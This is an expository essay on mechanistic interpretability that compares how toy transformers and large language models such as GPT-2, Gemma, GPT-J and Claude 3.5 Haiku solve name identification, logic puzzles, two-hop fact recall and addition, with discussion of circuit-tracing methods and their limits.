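Even when researchers are confident about how a toy transformer solves a task, a large language model may solve the same task differently. A strategy can transfer in three senses, and each needs its own test:

- The language model may behave like the toy, giving the same answers and making the same mistakes. Researchers can test this from outputs alone, as Guo and colleagues did with Llama2-7B.
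- It may contain similar components, such as attention heads that attend to the same parts of the prompt. The evidence comes from attention patterns, probes and ablation.
- It may go through the same causal steps. Researchers test this by patching an intermediate value and checking whether the answer changes as the toy's algorithm predicts.

### Indirect object identification

The next word after "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a bag to" should be "Mary". Predicting this name is known as indirect object identification. In 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small performs this task and described a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads working in several stages.

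A network trained only on this task can do it with two heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, used sequences that contain two names and then repeat one of them. The network has to give the other name, so the correct answer to "John Mary John" is "Mary". A one-layer network with one head gave each name a probability of about 50 per cent, while one with two heads was always right.

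The first head attends about equally to the first two names and raises the scores of both. The second head attends to the repeated name and to the other one, and mainly raises the correct name's score while lowering the wrong one's. If the two effects are equally strong, the wrong name cancels out:

$$(\text{correct} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{correct} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{correct}.$$

The two heads' roles are not fully separate, because the second head also raises both scores a little. Adhikari inferred these roles from attention patterns and the direction of each head's output, without ablating either head.

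A two-layer network with one head per layer also solved the task, but its second head relied on information that the first had gathered. Accuracy fell almost to zero when Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries. So two toy models trained on the same sequences can use different mechanisms, and GPT-2 may use neither.

Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit is more complicated because GPT-2 has to do many other things. That may be part of the reason, but the toy's task was also much easier. It used six names in fixed positions, and every training batch contained all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect score doesn't show that the network could handle a new pair of names. GPT-2 has to find the names wherever they occur. Training a small network only on full sentences of this kind would help separate the two explanations.

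### Logic puzzles

Hong and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, compared a toy transformer with three pretrained models on problems like this one:

> A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?

The model has to write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true". Before it can write the first letter, it has to find the rule about C and the facts about A and B, and choose between the two facts. Hong and colleagues therefore studied the model's activity just before that letter.

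They paired each prompt with one that asked about E instead of C, for which the proof begins with D. They then looked for attention heads whose activity, when patched in from the second prompt, pushed the answer from A towards D. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, these heads formed four families:

1. Rule-locating heads attend from the C in the question to the C at the end of its rule.
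2. Rule-moving heads copy this information to the final position, where the model writes its answer.
3. Fact-processing heads attend to the sentence that states the relevant fact.
4. Decision heads attend to the A in that sentence, which becomes the answer.

Hong and colleagues also tested the rule-locating heads using a prompt with the two rules in the opposite order, which leaves the answer unchanged. If these heads find the rule by matching queries against keys, giving them keys from the reordered prompt should make them attend to the wrong rule. This change reduced the model's preference for the right answer, and it had a larger effect in these heads than in any others.

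Thirteen heads preserved 94 per cent of that preference when every other head kept its activity from the prompt about E. Leaving out any one of the four families reduced the figure to 17 per cent or less, and in three of the four cases the model favoured the answer to the other question. But the two prompts had the same rules and facts, so the remaining heads could still supply any information that didn't depend on the question. The test therefore shows that the thirteen heads carry the question's influence on the answer, but not that they solve the problem alone.

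The toy model has three layers, three heads per layer and no MLPs. Its strategy depends on which kind of chain the question is about. For a simple chain such as "P implies T, T implies S", the second layer finds the answer and the third copies it. For a chain with "and" or "or", the first two layers produce a partial answer and the third completes it.

One direction in the second layer's output controls the choice between these two modes. When Hong and colleagues subtracted this direction on questions about the simple chain, the toy model consistently began the proof for the other chain. Adding it on questions about the other chain made the third layer attend to the question, as it does for simple chains, but the model usually failed to give the simple chain's answer. The second layer had probably not computed that answer, so the third layer could not copy it.

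| | Toy transformer | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | About 83%, on "or" rules only | 86%, on "and" and "or" rules |
| Components | Three layers with overlapping jobs | Four families of heads | The same four families, plus heads that attend to "and" and "or" |
| Route to the answer | Depends on the kind of chain | Mostly one family after another | Some fact-processing heads bypass the decision heads |

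The third pretrained model, Mistral-7B, also has the four families. Hong and colleagues call the mechanisms in the three language models analogous but not identical. The toy model's mechanism is much less similar to these, although the toy model gives the same kind of proof and is right more often.

According to Hong and colleagues, the language models do little computation until they reach the question, while the toy model starts earlier. One of their main results for the toy is that a probe can read the simple chain's answer with more than 97 per cent accuracy, but the probe is applied at the question's position, so it can't show what the toy had computed before then. The comparison also involves differences other than size, since the toy had no MLPs, was given longer chains, and was trained only on this task.

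### Recalling two facts from the weights

Guo and colleagues put both facts in the prompt, but a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas has to recall both from its weights. Balesni, Korbak and Evans studied this ability in fine-tuned language models in 2024. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that language models can sometimes answer such questions without writing out the steps, but often fail even when they know both facts.

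Zhang and colleagues used an eight-layer toy transformer to look for the reason. They followed the design of a 2024 study by Wang, Yue and colleagues, in which toy models learned two-hop recall only after very long training. The toy learned 40,000 invented facts, each presented alone. It also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions that used only 95 per cent of the facts. In the table, the facts used in these questions are labelled "practised" and the other 5 per cent "isolated".

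| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Isolated | Practised | Rises later in training |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance |

The toy can therefore use an isolated fact as the first fact in a question but not as the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to where the toy looks up each fact. By layer 5, it has found the middle item (Texas, in the Dallas question) and holds a vector for it. The layers above layer 5 then look up the second fact.

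To check whether this vector meant the same thing across facts, they replaced it with a vector for the same item from a different fact. Early in training, the replacement usually made the toy model's answer wrong. Later it stopped doing so, first with vectors from practised facts and then with vectors from isolated ones. Each improvement coincided with the rise in accuracy in the corresponding row of the table.

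The second lookup fails because training on an isolated fact doesn't teach the upper layers to look it up. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers can find the answer and the upper layers just pass it to the output, so training stores the fact in the lower layers.

Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors, without any two-hop questions. Accuracy rose substantially on the questions the model had failed. In the second, they built a looped network that runs the same four layers twice, so both lookups can use the same stored facts. It scored 97 per cent when only the second fact was isolated and 84 per cent when both were. On natural-language questions derived from Wikidata, the corresponding scores were 79 and 66 per cent.

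All these networks learned from data designed for the experiment, so the results don't show that pretrained models fail for the same reason, though there is some evidence that they do. In 2024 work cited by Zhang and colleagues, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues found that language models often retrieved the middle item but did not use it in their upper layers.

A more specific test is to fine-tune a language model on a fact in isolation, then ask two-hop questions that require that fact. If the language model works like the toy model, it should be able to use the new fact as the first of the two facts but not as the second, provided that fine-tuning lasts long enough for the fact to produce the model's usual vector for the middle item. Equal failure in both positions would need another explanation.

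### Replacing a language model's MLPs

Finding a step such as Texas inside a commercial model is harder, because its neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with this by training a learned replacement model, which substitutes more readable units, called features, for the neurons in the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activity of the features at layer $\ell'$, the replacement for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

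$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where each $W$ is a table of learned weights. Training reduces the difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the real output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

In an 18-layer test model, the best version of the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that left out the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement by adding "error nodes", which supply the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors and hold them fixed.

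The corrected version always gives the original model's output. This match is not evidence about the model's mechanisms, because the error nodes would correct the output however bad the features were. The corrections do make the features' direct effects on one another easy to calculate, since each effect is a feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight. Researchers draw the strongest effects as a graph.

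*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such a graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, as two-hop recall predicts. But the model also used a shortcut to Austin that didn't go through Texas.

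Ameisen and colleagues measured faithfulness more generally by comparing the graphs with the effects of changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew from layer to layer, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

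Some of these checks can't fail. The usual intervention holds the model's activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

Because attention is held fixed, the graphs also don't explain why a head attends where it does. They would miss most of the strategy in Guo and colleagues' toy model, which follows a chain by choosing where to attend. Features that span several layers can hide steps too. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement model with separate features for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this.

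Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from that quarter. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, an interpretability website.

### Addition in large models

Toy transformers that add modulo a prime place the numbers on circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) looks for the same structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It reports circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, together with a straight line that tracks the size of the number, and calls this combination a helix.

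For example, to add 36 and 59, start with the circle that repeats every ten numbers, where 36 is six-tenths of the way round and 59 is nine-tenths. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. The circle that repeats every hundred numbers gives the last two digits, 95, and the line can distinguish 95 from 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activity for the right one. Patching in the real activity raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34. Patching in the helix's closest fit to that activity raised it by up to 7.21, and a standard compression with the same number of dimensions by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the method does not work with just any arrangement of the numbers.

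In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy both numbers' helices to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark regard the sum's helix as compelling evidence for the clock algorithm, but the pizza algorithm would also put the sum on circles, and they could not isolate the step that distinguishes the two algorithms. GPT-J represents numbers the way the toy model does, with periods that suit decimal numbers, but it may combine them differently.

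In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came to an apparently opposite conclusion. They argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one such neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. The answer 158 comes from many of these small contributions added together, not from any single neuron.

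In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for each operation, and 91 per cent of them matched a pattern on the researchers' list. Removing all the neurons that matched a given pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and had a smaller effect on other prompts. More heuristic neurons applied to the prompts the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the right answer slightly less support. The researchers had expected the model to fail where too few heuristics applied.

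Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found something similar. One path uses features such as "something near 36 plus something near 60" to estimate that the answer is about 92. Another computes the final digit, 5, from 6 and 9, and the two paths together produce 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the paths they traced.

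Interventions mostly supported the two paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the final digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have produced 92, but Claude output 91.

Features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, are there for a mathematical reason. Before any threshold, a feature's input is the sum of a contribution $f$ from the first number and a contribution $g$ from the second. Suppose that one feature tried to detect every sum equal to 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but

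$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)].$$

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and features for pairs of digits provide one. The clock algorithm solves the same problem by multiplying sines and cosines instead.

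The helix and the heuristics are largely compatible because they describe the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can get the last digit from the circle that repeats every ten numbers. When Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves and straight lines, they preserved roughly 75 per cent of the performance those neurons gave.

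The accounts conflict over whether the helix is a full explanation. Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which waves don't describe well. The helix also did worse than the standard compression on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

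Whether the result counts as an algorithm depends partly on how the word is defined. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' mistakes with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a clock with slightly inaccurate angles would also make mistakes. A better test would be to rotate only the ten-number circle for the sum, by the same amount on many prompts. The final digit should change by the same amount every time if the model uses a clock, but would probably change on only some prompts if it uses a collection of separate heuristics.

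### Mixed training and spare layers

A language model learns addition from text in which sums take many forms. One of Claude's features for 6 + 9 is also active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number, 36, to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998. A toy model trained only on sums would never have to detect that a citation involves addition. Mixed training can therefore add mechanisms that control when a familiar one is used, and studying the toy model does not help explain them.

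Spare capacity also lets a model keep several strategies at once, as Claude does when it reaches "Austin" through both two-hop recall and a shortcut. Suppressing the toy model's strategy may then leave the answer unchanged, as can happen when backup heads take over. Looking only for that strategy would miss the others.

The spare layers might be useful for harder problems. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The model has to name the relationship between the first and last person, which requires combining two to ten relationships. The pretrained models had up to 14 billion parameters.

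Using the logit lens, Curth and colleagues found that in some of the larger models the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference. Patching experiments suggested that models generally spend more layers combining information when the story is longer. A strategy that follows one link at a time and one that doubles the number of links it covers at each step would both need more layers for longer chains, so this result doesn't show whether the models use either one.

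Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 per cent accuracy on ten-step stories at intermediate layers but only 10 per cent at the last layer, where its most likely output was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think the drop is partly because the model's later training used a different prompt format. Comparing only its final answers with a toy model's would have missed most of what it had computed.

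Fine-tuning on the stories made the model's use of depth more clearly adaptive, especially when the researchers let the model lose its general language ability. This suggests that the need to handle ordinary text limits how far a model can organise its layers around one task. A toy transformer doesn't have to handle ordinary text, which may be why its strategies look so orderly. Researchers could test this by gradually adding ordinary text to a toy model's training data and checking when its strategy changes.
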